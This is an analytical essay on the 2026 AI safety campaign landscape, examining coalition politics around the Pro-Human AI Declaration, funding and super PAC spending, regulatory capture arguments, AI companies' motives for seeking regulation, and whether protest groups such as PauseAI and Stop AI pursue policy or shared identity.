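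More than 40 organisations backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) at its launch, according to the NBC News report *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. By November 2026, the declaration had 313 organisations and 908 individuals as signatories, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business.

The declaration has 33 clauses, and 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. But the Future of Life Institute had chosen whom to invite, and agreeing to the draft meant agreeing only with the "spirit" of the principles. Most clauses describe a good result without specifying who would enforce it or pay for it.

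A bill would have to settle those questions. The table matches some clauses with the groups that have the most reason to want them. The last column is a judgement about who might object to a law based on each clause.

| Group | Clause it has most reason to want | Who might object to a law |
|---|---|---|
| Groups focused on extinction | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Unions whose members build data centres |
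| Unions | Broad sharing of AI's economic benefits | Conservatives who oppose higher taxes |
| Parents' and family-policy groups | No exploiting of children's emotional attachment to AI | Privacy campaigners, if companies must check every user's age |
| Religious groups | No legal personhood for AI | Few people in the coalition |
| Civil liberties groups | No limits on free speech, and control over personal data | Parents who want companies to monitor children's chats |
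| Critics of big technology companies | No AI monopolies | Safety groups, if their rules cost too much for small companies |

The dispute over children's chatbots would probably come early. A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, and the surest way to find out is to ask everyone for identification. A parents' group might accept that, but a privacy group might see it as the kind of data collection it signed the declaration to prevent.

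On the day of the launch, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American union federation, endorsed the spirit of the declaration but issued its own statement asking for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and AI that doesn't displace workers. None of the declaration's 33 clauses includes these demands. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also says it wants AI to serve American workers, but it could easily support that aim and still oppose a law that gives unions more power.

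Such a coalition is better suited to stopping a bill than to writing one, because its members can oppose the same bill for different reasons. In 2025, politicians from both parties opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws without having to agree on what the states should do.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Both invested early in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic fund that also supports Transformer. An investor in Anthropic has a financial reason to favour rules that hurt its competitors, but also to oppose a pause.

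Some of the money comes from people who work in AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) names a researcher at OpenAI and another at Redwood, an AI safety organisation, among the donors to candidates who favour regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, has raised $11.7 million.

Donors told Curi that they mainly feared industry money would frighten politicians into silence. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gives to both parties, had watched his own industry's money influence candidates' positions in 2024 and didn't want AI companies to do the same. His motive is instrumental, but he wants to protect candidates who take AI's risks seriously, whatever law they choose.

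Pull the Plug's backer is anonymous, so outsiders can't check what that person stands to gain. Published accounts of the campaigns can also have financial links to them. The NBC reporter who covered the declaration disclosed that the organisation funding the reporter's fellowship had received money from the Future of Life Institute, though neither organisation had any input in the NBC report.

Campaign groups now spend much of their money on reaching the public. The Future of Life Institute budgeted up to $8 million for advertisements in five states (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). It has also funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society.

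ControlAI has a practical reason to sponsor other people's videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million.

The largest campaign of this kind began on 3 October 2026, when a group called Team Human published videos with support from the Center for AI Safety. The videos' creators had more than 300 million subscribers between them and asked their audiences to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to legislators but didn't say in its announcement whether it had paid the creators. In the same weeks, it helped run a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes, and a retreat in Los Angeles for actors and media executives.

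### Visible concern and manufactured concern

A donor who pays the train fare of someone who already wanted to march against AI is making an existing concern visible, whereas paying an actor to carry a placard creates a false appearance of concern. Most paid videos try to persuade people instead. A viewer frightened by a sponsored video is really frightened, even though money helped cause the fear.

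Creators don't necessarily share their sponsors' views. Hank Green's science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, but Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The episode had 1.8 million views, but this doesn't mean that all its viewers share ControlAI's fears, since even the host may not.

Team Human's 300 million subscribers are also weak evidence of concern. Someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times, and many subscribers won't have watched the videos. The number of signatures would be more informative, especially if the Center asked the signatories to do something harder a few months later, such as call a legislator. Those who do so unpaid, after the advertising has stopped, are probably sincere.

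It would also help to know what the creators had published before anyone paid them and whether they could criticise the sponsor. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, mostly covers AI as it relates to work. About 70% of her audience are women. Women worry more about AI than men do, but few were at the San Francisco march. If her followers were already worried about their jobs, the fellowship made their concern more visible.

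Researchers could measure how much the Future of Life Institute's advertisements changed opinion by comparing the states where they ran (Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina) with similar states where they didn't, before and after the campaign. The comparison would be imperfect because the Institute didn't choose the states at random.

Polls can exaggerate concern too. The Institute reports that Americans prefer human control of AI to speed by eight to one. Respondents could choose humans in charge with strong oversight, fast and lightly regulated AI, or "not sure". No option suited people who wanted humans in charge but light regulation.

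Independent polls still suggest that much of the concern is real. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. The survey doesn't show how much the campaigns' advertising contributed to support for a pause.

The most detailed accusation of manufactured concern is about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) claims that the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people who run groups funded through Tallinn's giving. It also claims that, in a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted it, 76% were foreign.

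Even if both claims are correct, they prove little. People who run AI safety groups would probably share such a post quickly, whoever funds them. Most people in the world are foreign to the United States, so the 76% is meaningful only when compared with the share for other posts that spread as widely. Evidence that the accounts were paid, or that one person controlled many of them, would be far more damaging.

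### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new company join the main US airlines. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks AI companies want something similar.

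In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how rules that benefit a particular group can win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to keep them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this account to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. Andreessen has a financial interest himself, because he invests in companies that AI regulation could restrict.

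Yandle's account doesn't require the Baptists to be dishonest or to take the bootleggers' money. They would have wanted the same law if bootleggers had never existed. So a safety rule that would make Anthropic richer isn't evidence that PauseAI is working for Anthropic. The account is more useful for predicting which rules will pass. Bootleggers had good reason to support laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, but they would have fought a law that stopped people from drinking.

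A compulsory safety audit could work like Sunday closing. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year, an invented figure. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Sacks made this argument against the plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in November 2026. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

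However, the result depends on which companies the law covers. If it applied only to models that cost more than $1 billion to train, the start-up would pay nothing until it grew large enough to compete with Anthropic. Congress could exempt the small custom models Sacks was worried about, but some safety advocates would object because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

A prohibition on superintelligence would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from selling the most valuable product they hope to build. A pause could still help them a little by preserving their lead over smaller companies, but it's hard to see why they would prefer a pause to audits.

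Much of the research on regulatory capture concerns rules that are too weak. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems politicians discuss.

*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes how campaigners in Washington state wanted to ban police from using facial recognition, but the state instead passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits. Brennan and colleagues fear that Congress will likewise pass an AI law that hardly affects large companies, requiring them to disclose some information and forbidding states to demand more. Sacks instead fears rules that only large companies can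 afford. A single law could hardly do both to the same companies, but either could serve a large company's interests.

### What each side has spent

Critics also call AI safety advocacy a front for billionaires or for established AI companies. Wealthy donors pay for much of it, but they also fund its opponents. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network supports a single set of national rules and opposes stricter state laws. Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want more oversight.

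The table's fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its figures for spending on races for Congress are CNBC's calculations, as reported by UA.News. The information on Meta's plans comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

| | For stronger safeguards | For lighter or uniform rules |
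|---|---|---|
| Raised | $80 million (Public First Action) | $125 million (Leading the Future) |
| Spent on primaries | $32.1 million | about $26 million |
| Spent on the general election by 20 October 2026 | $6.9 million | about $8 million |
| Planned for state contests | no comparable figure | $65 million (Meta) |

The side that wants stronger safeguards had therefore spent about $39 million on federal races, against $34 million for its opponents. These figures are approximate, because CNBC's total is about $5.5 million higher than the sum of its component figures. Curi reports $48 million for the safety side, but her figure includes gifts from individuals.

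Leading the Future also still had $34 million in reserve in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent more than $21 million on one congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety bill, was a candidate.

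The charge about established companies is strongest against Public First. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network. Scripps News puts this at half of all the nonprofit's donations, but the share may be nearer 40%. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) appeared three weeks before Anthropic gave its second $20 million, which would have taken the total to $100 million.

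Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gifts to influence elections. The gifts can still help the group do so, because using them for advertisements about policy frees other donors' money for candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

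The charge does not fit the protest groups or many of the nonprofits well. Stop the AI Race has marched to Anthropic's offices several times. In November 2026, several AI safety nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in California to stop them from developing new models. If the nonprofits win, Anthropic will lose far more than it could gain from a favourable audit rule.

Money can still make campaigners timid, even if they aren't a front for AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and now a critic of the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates weren't trying to help the companies. But he thought many were at risk of being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

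### Why Anthropic and OpenAI ask for regulation

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", the employee letter of July 2026. They may have been sincerely worried, wanted rules that would hold back their rivals, or wanted to look responsible. A sincerely worried company should be willing to accept burdens that its rivals don't share, such as delaying a model. A company that wants to hold back rivals should prefer rules that restrict them more than itself. A company that mainly cares about its reputation should make promises that attract publicity but require little of it and are easy to drop.

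A company with any of these motives could support rules that bind everyone, since even a sincere company may be unwilling to stop alone. Its later behaviour is therefore better evidence of its motives than its endorsement, which is poor evidence.

The companies' early commitments were mostly about oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that on 12 September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and laptops at Anthropic, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. That month, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a future model it would delay as part of the plan.

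That looks like concern for reputation. Experts told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour before planned stock market listings. But outside evaluators are a risk to a company, because they may find things it would rather keep private. OpenAI also put off its listing, saying it would continue its safety work.

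Both companies later accepted some delay. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September. In November, Axios reports, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had postponed the release of frontier models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. No law required these delays, and six weeks can matter in a close race, so they are the best evidence that the companies' concern is at least partly sincere. But the companies also had a commercial reason to be careful, because AI agents that break into other companies' systems could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

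The evidence that Anthropic wants to restrict its rivals is mixed. The company didn't sign the July letter defending open-weight models. In its own statement a few days later, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations, whether or not it made anyone safer. But Willison (2026) notes that Amodei also denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models.

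Townhall complains that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but left out product liability, which would make companies pay for harm their products cause. Liability could cost Anthropic much more than an audit. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which was written without the industry, calls for product liability.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November fit this suspicion less well. He suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government should be able to block training or releases. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Townhall claims, a wait that long could shrink the leaders' advantage by half or more, unless the developers trailing them also had to wait.

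Critics also suspect Amodei because he wants the government to help competitors discuss how fast to develop AI. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, calls the plan a cartel. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement between AI companies to slow down could break American competition law even if its purpose was safety, so companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would also need the government's help.

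OpenAI is harder to explain as a single actor. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside the company, according to Curi. On 30 November he and Altman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have wanted national limits on superintelligence and no state laws.

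A company also risks little by asking for a law when nobody expects one to pass. Trump had dismissed the need for new AI rules, and Congress had passed none eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies' motives would be easier to judge if a strict bill came close to passing. Companies could then either accept liability and government power to block their models, or lobby for optional audits, as Microsoft did in Washington state.

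## Whether campaigns pursue policy or express a shared identity

Organisers of protests outside AI companies' offices nearly always say that they want a policy, but critics suspect that many protesters mainly want to show which side they're on. Protesters' actions are better evidence of their motives than the positions they endorse, and the same is true of the companies.

### Expression, identity and strategy

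Economists who study expressive behaviour often compare voting with cheering at a football match. A fan watching at home cheers because they support the team, without expecting to change the score. In a 2011 article, Alan Hamlin and Colin Jennings took a broad view of such behaviour, in which people can value a political act for what it expresses, whether that is a moral belief, loyalty to a group or a sense of who they are.

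People may therefore call for things they wouldn't choose if the decision were theirs. A marcher in a crowd of 300 can demand that companies switch off all their AI without worrying about the consequences, because her voice won't decide anything. If the decision were hers, she might hesitate because her hospital uses AI to read scans.

In a 2001 review of research on collective identity, Francesca Polletta and James Jasper pointed out that protest can create a sense of belonging as well as draw on it. Groups also sometimes choose tactics that fit how they see themselves. A group that prides itself on being respectable, for example, may refuse to block a door even where blocking it would work. Polletta and Jasper warned against using identity to explain whatever self-interest can't, and S in the joining formula can be misused in the same way.

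In a 1997 comparison of four campaigns for lesbian and gay rights, Mary Bernstein treated identity as something campaigners can use to win laws. Activists sometimes stressed their similarities to the majority and sometimes their differences, depending on their dealings with officials, opponents and other groups in the movement. So a campaign that talks constantly about who its members are may still be pursuing a law.

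Pursuing policy and expressing a shared identity often help each other, since a campaign needs people to come back, and those who feel they belong are more likely to. Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined a Stop the AI Race march, seems to have had both aims in mind. He believes the world would benefit from a pause and was impressed that the group had an objective it could conceivably achieve. He also came out "in support of simplicity and clarity", and he could express that support whether or not any company paused.

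Asking people about their motives can't settle which aim dominates. Policy is the more respectable answer, and organisers also have a reason to give it when they are raising money. PauseAI's fullest account of its strategy, for example, is also an appeal to donors who judge projects by their results. Protesters who mainly want to express a shared identity usually do so by demanding a law, so either kind of protester could sincerely say "we want a ban". It is more informative to look at what a group does when the action that feels right to its members isn't the one most likely to change policy.

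### Four tests

None of these scholars offered a way to sort AI campaigns. The tests below apply their ideas in a new way that nobody has validated, and the conclusions are matters of judgement.

- Is the demand addressed to someone able to grant it? A group that wants a result needs the right listener, while a group that wants to state its values can state them to anybody.
- Does the group change tactics that fail? If the act is its own reward, failure is no reason to stop.
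- Does it accept partial wins? Half a law is worth something to people who want the law, but it may feel like a betrayal to people who want to oppose the industry.
- Does it work with people who share the policy but not the outlook? They're useful for passing a bill and poor company for anyone who came to be among their own kind.

Each test can give the wrong answer. A group pursuing policy may protest against a company that is bound to refuse, hoping that a minister will see the protest on the news. Some tactics take years to work. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, a law that delays it by a month is worth little, so a group can reasonably reject it. A group may turn away an ally who would frighten legislators. The tests also apply only to organisations, whose members may march for reasons the organisers don't share.

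### PauseAI's theory of change

A theory of change explains how a group's work is supposed to lead to its goal. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes gave one for PauseAI's international network, which Fournes runs, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

A member of the European Parliament might get an excellent briefing on AI risk, believe it, and still do nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government wants to attract, and none of her constituents has written to her about it. If she had heard for six months from voters who will remember the issue at the next election, the same briefing could persuade her to act, because she would have their support. PauseAI wants to provide a constituency of such voters that politicians can see and count.

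Some evidence supports this story. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. However, she was only one politician, speaking to her hosts, and her request may have been a polite refusal.

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause would require a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan ready for use, and an organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the ability to respond to events, and leaves the rest to experts and policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They organise around a pause because they think a movement can't rally behind a list of carefully hedged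 policies.

On this account, protests signal how many people care and how much. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. AI safety campaigns are weakest on numbers. Even the highest estimate for the November 2026 march in London, about a thousand people, is fewer than two marchers for each of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies.

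PauseAI does fairly well on the first test. Governments can sign a treaty, although none can do so alone. For the February march, campaigners also made requests that the recipients could have granted. PauseAI (2026) asked chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. The coalition behind the march asked the UK government to back a global pause, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

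PauseAI has also changed how it contacts politicians. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing his first email to a politician, and when he got a meeting, a staff member claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. His chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies, as people do when they care about the result. The wider network has a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. The tool gave PauseAI its first real participation figures, so for most of its existence the group couldn't have known which campaigns people were joining. Even now, a count of emails only measures effort and doesn't show whether a legislator changed position.

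The group accepts partial wins. Sixty policymakers signed an open letter from its British branch to Demis Hassabis, which said Google DeepMind had failed to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. Da Rui and Fournes don't prove that the letter caused this, but a group that cared only about taking a stand against AI companies would have little reason to point out that the institute got early access.

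PauseAI's record with allies is more mixed. It marched with Pull the Plug, but it refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence or undermine its aims, and it keeps its distance from what it calls general anti-AI sentiment. This selectiveness could be strategic, since legislators might confuse the groups, but a group that was simply proud of being reasonable would do the same.

PauseAI US has more trouble working with people who share its fears. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, a policy advocate complained that PauseAI US's leader, Holly Elmore, had repeatedly attacked him online for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said this made it hard to work with the group. Alvaro Cuba, one of its three employees, replied that Elmore confronts people who join AI companies and tells them it is wrong, and that he agrees with her. He also said the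 group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff.

Condemning people can also be a strategy, because fewer engineers might take AI jobs if their friends disapproved. But that's a much weaker reason to attack someone who lobbies for AI regulation and could be useful in Congress.

### Stop the AI Race and the conditional pause

Stop the AI Race has the demand that looks easiest to grant. Its March 2026 event page asked Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to promise that their companies would stop if their rivals did. Each could have made the promise immediately, because his company would not have to stop alone.

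The same feature makes the promise weak. If five companies make it, each has agreed to stop if the other four do, but none has agreed to go first, so all five can carry on without breaking their word. The promises would remove the excuse that rivals will never agree, but somebody, most obviously governments, would still have to set a date and check that everyone had stopped.

The organisers have been willing to accept partial gains. SFist (2026) quotes them telling supporters that Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, the main request of their protest at Google DeepMind four months earlier. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports his actual words as "I think so." The group treated this as progress and kept asking for a firm commitment.

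The group has also made its plan more specific. SFist noted in March that it hadn't made clear what a pause was supposed to achieve. By July, according to Hindustan Times, the group wanted researchers to use the pause to work on narrower AI applications and on safety, and wanted the pause to cover China.

It is harder to judge whether the September march was meant to change policy. Trazzi, the group's main organiser, wrote that Amodei and Altman had asked the US government to intervene and that it hadn't answered, so the marchers would ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Turning to a new target after the first didn't respond suggests that the group wanted a result. But a mayor almost certainly can't stop a company from training a model, especially in a data centre in another state. The declaration would have been mostly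 symbolic, though press coverage might have brought it to Washington's attention. Africanews reports that protesters also urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to leave their jobs, which the employees had the power to do.

Thirteen groups joined the July march. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the AI safety world and half from groups such as those opposing data centres. So Stop the AI Race does work with people who have a different outlook, although some of them may not share its policy either. During the march Trazzi led chants of expletives against Altman and Amodei. The chants seem unlikely to have made either man more willing to promise anything, but they may well have made the marchers feel more like a group.

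### Stop AI and Pull the Plug

In July 2025, Stop AI (2025) announced a peaceful protest at OpenAI's office under the heading "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The group wants a ban on AGI. OpenAI could stop its own work, but it can't ban anyone else's, and its stated mission is to build AGI. The protest made sense as a way to get a ban only if it was aimed mainly at the public or a government.

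Stop AI has varied its tactics, from blocking doors to hunger strikes, while keeping the same demand and often the same target. Nobody has offered it a partial ban, so it hasn't had to decide whether to accept one. Refusing would still be consistent with its beliefs, because people who expect AGI to kill everyone would see little value in a law that permits AGI with safeguards.

Stop AI's treatment of possible allies is the strongest evidence that it aims to express a shared identity. According to Transformer, a Stop AI protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio in April 2025, and the group has criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky on social media. Both men also want a halt, and legislators who might support a ban are likely to listen to them. Yet the group accepted the support of Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI safety field, so it doesn't reject everyone with a different outlook.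 It seems to object mainly to people it considers too close to the AI companies or to the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work.

Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide AI policy, with the UK government paying for them and carrying out their decisions. According to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*, an assembly is a group of about 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery to represent the public, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. A government could meet this demand, but it would be agreeing to policies before seeing them. Transformer notes that earlier movements asking for assemblies on climate and economics rarely made much headway.

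This is an odd demand for people who only want to oppose AI. An assembly might hear the experts and vote for faster development with a few more safeguards, and a group that had called for binding decisions would have to accept the result. Nobody knows whether Pull the Plug's members would accept it. In *Let People Control AI*, the group says it will set up an assembly itself if the government refuses. After its march on 5 December, it planned a meeting on the results of what it calls the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. It therefore seems willing to use an assembly even if the government hasn't promised to follow its decisions.

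Its direct action is less clearly connected to that demand, since Nvidia executives can't grant an assembly. Formosa Deportiva reports that when the group had about 300 members, one member's speech from a chair at a London AI conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram and some attention from the Washington Post. The speech was good strategy if those likes bring in recruits or worry a minister; otherwise it was mainly a performance that many people enjoyed.

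Frieda Lurken, one of the founders, told Transformer that campaigners don't have to choose between present and future harms, because there are "good points on both sides". That openness made the February march with PauseAI possible.

| Test | PauseAI | Stop the AI Race | Stop AI | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses someone able to grant the demand | Mostly, though a treaty needs many governments | Yes in March and July, doubtful in September | Doubtful | Yes for the government, no for Nvidia |
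| Changes tactics that fail | Yes, but has only recently measured participation | Yes | Tactics vary, the target hardly does | Too early to judge |
| Accepts partial wins | Yes | Yes | Untested | Apparently |
| Works with people of a different outlook | Yes, within limits; less so in the US | Yes | Seldom | Yes |

Three of the four groups mostly act as if they want a policy. The evidence for this is weakest for Stop AI, but two of its four results are hard to interpret. These results don't show what individual participants want.

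### The dispute among AI safety researchers

Some of the strongest critics of AI safety protests share the protesters' fears. They argue that the protesters copy the look of the civil rights movement without the organisation that made it powerful, and that the public increasingly sees activists as caring more about their cause than about the truth. Politicians who have seen the protests may then take experts on AI risk less seriously.

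Critics also worry that a movement against something attracts people who enjoy opposing things and may not stop when they should. Their usual example is environmentalism, which won public support and many laws, but parts of the movement also fought nuclear power, which has very low carbon emissions. AI policy is at least as technical as energy policy. Critics would rather place careful people in governments, companies and think tanks, and they point out that supporters who change their minds can't end a movement by leaving it.

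A founding director of PauseAI Australia gave some evidence for this worry in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post. He wrote that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, but that the group always brings its message to politicians and journalists back to extinction. Keeping to that message may be manageable while a few experienced volunteers do most of the talking, but it would be harder in a movement a hundred times larger.

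Another commenter passed on the objection that companies or politicians could take over a mass movement and use its support for a law that strengthens the largest companies. Da Rui replied that this happens to crowds without a clear demand or much organisation, such as Occupy Wall Street. PauseAI hopes that trained members will notice when somebody is trying to use them. An Australian volunteer described a case in which a member suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a colleague from another country who had worked on climate change warned that companies could use the guidelines to look responsible without changing anything. This is encouraging, though a company's lobbyists would be harder to spot than a friend making a suggestion.

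The organisers' main reply is that marches will be small if people march only with well-informed people who agree with them. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city would march over AI and that 100 of them mainly fear extinction. A movement limited to those 100 would be a tenth the size of a broad one that attracted all 1,000, though the broad one could do so only if they agreed on something to ask for. Alexander thought that such a march basically had to include a mixed crowd, and Fournes told the London marchers, "We do not agree on everything," as quoted in Transformer.

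A large crowd helps only if politicians understand what the marchers want. If they see 1,000 people who dislike AI, they may pass only a minor law. The organisers rely on a simple demand to prevent this. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who came to the February march because of present harms ended up supporting a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes give no figures, and it was easy to support a pause at an assembly that followed a march co-organised by PauseAI. Asking everyone the same question at the start and end of the day would have given better evidence.

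Da Rui and Fournes also want experts to make the argument and crowds to show that voters care, which a thousand clumsy letters can do. Fournes compares politicians to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. A full, ordinary restaurant is the safe choice because, if the meal is bad, plenty of other people made the same mistake. An empty one may be better, but whoever picked it will get all the blame if it isn't. He wants PauseAI to gather enough visible supporters that politicians feel safe joining them.

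Legislators may also judge a protest by who attends. If the protesters seem strange or angry, a large protest can make legislators less receptive to the next expert they hear from than no protest would. The two sides disagree mainly about this effect, and neither offers direct evidence of it from AI protests.

Private persuasion sometimes works. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that international limits on human cloning came about without a strong constituency behind them, but they argue that AI is different because companies and governments have far more to gain from continuing. That seems right, since almost nobody was making money from cloning people. It also means that a march of a few hundred people exerts very little pressure compared with those incentives.

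### "Anti-AI" and "pro-human"

After Transformer published its guide to the protest groups in November 2025, PauseAI supporters objected in the comments to being called anti-AI. One wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", which was "COMPLETELY different". Another quoted PauseAI's website, which describes most of its members as techno-optimists and many as gadget lovers or AI developers. Transformer updated the article to clarify that the groups didn't all oppose every kind of AI.

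The objection is partly about accuracy, because a pause would leave existing systems in use, and partly strategic. Da Rui and Fournes list a reputation for being against technology among the main things that could make their movement fail. They expect such a reputation to be slow to repair, and they watch for supporters who describe themselves as against technology. In Bernstein's terms, PauseAI stresses what its members have in common with the majority, many of whom use AI.

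They have another reason to avoid a new identity. Drawing on work by Doug McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, they argue that friends bring people into a movement when joining fits an identity those people already have, such as worried parent or sensible professional who listens to experts. A worried parent can join PauseAI without changing who she is, but to join something "anti-AI" she might have to become a different sort of person, at least in her colleagues' eyes.

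A campaign that refuses the label "anti-AI" gives up a name that needs no explanation and that some people, such as the picture-book illustrators in London and whoever carried the "Stop slop" sign in San Francisco, might be glad to use. Newspapers use the label anyway, as Financial Express did when it called the July crowd "anti-AI marchers". Even Pull The Plug, which invites people to a March Against The Machines, says it is neither against technology nor anti-AI.

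The label "pro-human" has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, Team Human's videos and the group Humans First all invite people to identify with humanity, which includes everyone and could give people threatened by AI the shared identity they otherwise lack. However, a group identity usually depends on some people being outside the group, and hardly anyone claims to be against humans. Even the head of Microsoft's AI business signed the declaration. The label can bring together a union leader and a pastor, but it gives them very little guidance on which law to ask for.

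Governments can use the same language. In December 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He proposed an international agreement under which developers would have to be open about risks and let independent experts check their work. The proposal did not include a pause, which PauseAI UK had marched to demand from him a few weeks earlier.

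## What keeps campaigns going and what wears them down

An organisation can last for years even if few of its members stay that long. Marches through London in February and November 2026 each drew hundreds of people, but nobody knows how many went to both. The November crowd may have been mostly February's marchers, or mostly newcomers replacing people who had given up.

Public attention to an issue and participation in a campaign can rise and fall separately. Ten committed people can keep meeting every week without any press coverage, and heavy coverage doesn't always fill meetings. Sudden attention can harm a group that isn't ready for it, because tired volunteers then have hundreds of newcomers to train.

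### Why activists stay or leave

The closest evidence on individuals comes from the climate movement, where some of Pull the Plug's activists started out. *Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 current and former members of Extinction Rebellion in three Swedish cities. Half had been active for at least a year, and half had left at least a year earlier. Eighteen of the 26 had taken roles in which they were willing to break the law.

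People usually left for several reasons at once. Some doubted that the protests had any effect. One thought the group should have aimed at particular political decisions instead of "the system as a whole". Others had hoped for a mass movement but saw that the Swedish protests had stopped growing. One person never found a useful job to do, and their involvement "kind of just fizzled out". Another found the older members welcoming but never felt like one of them. Members also quarrelled over tactics, and in one local dispute outside mediators arrived too late to help.

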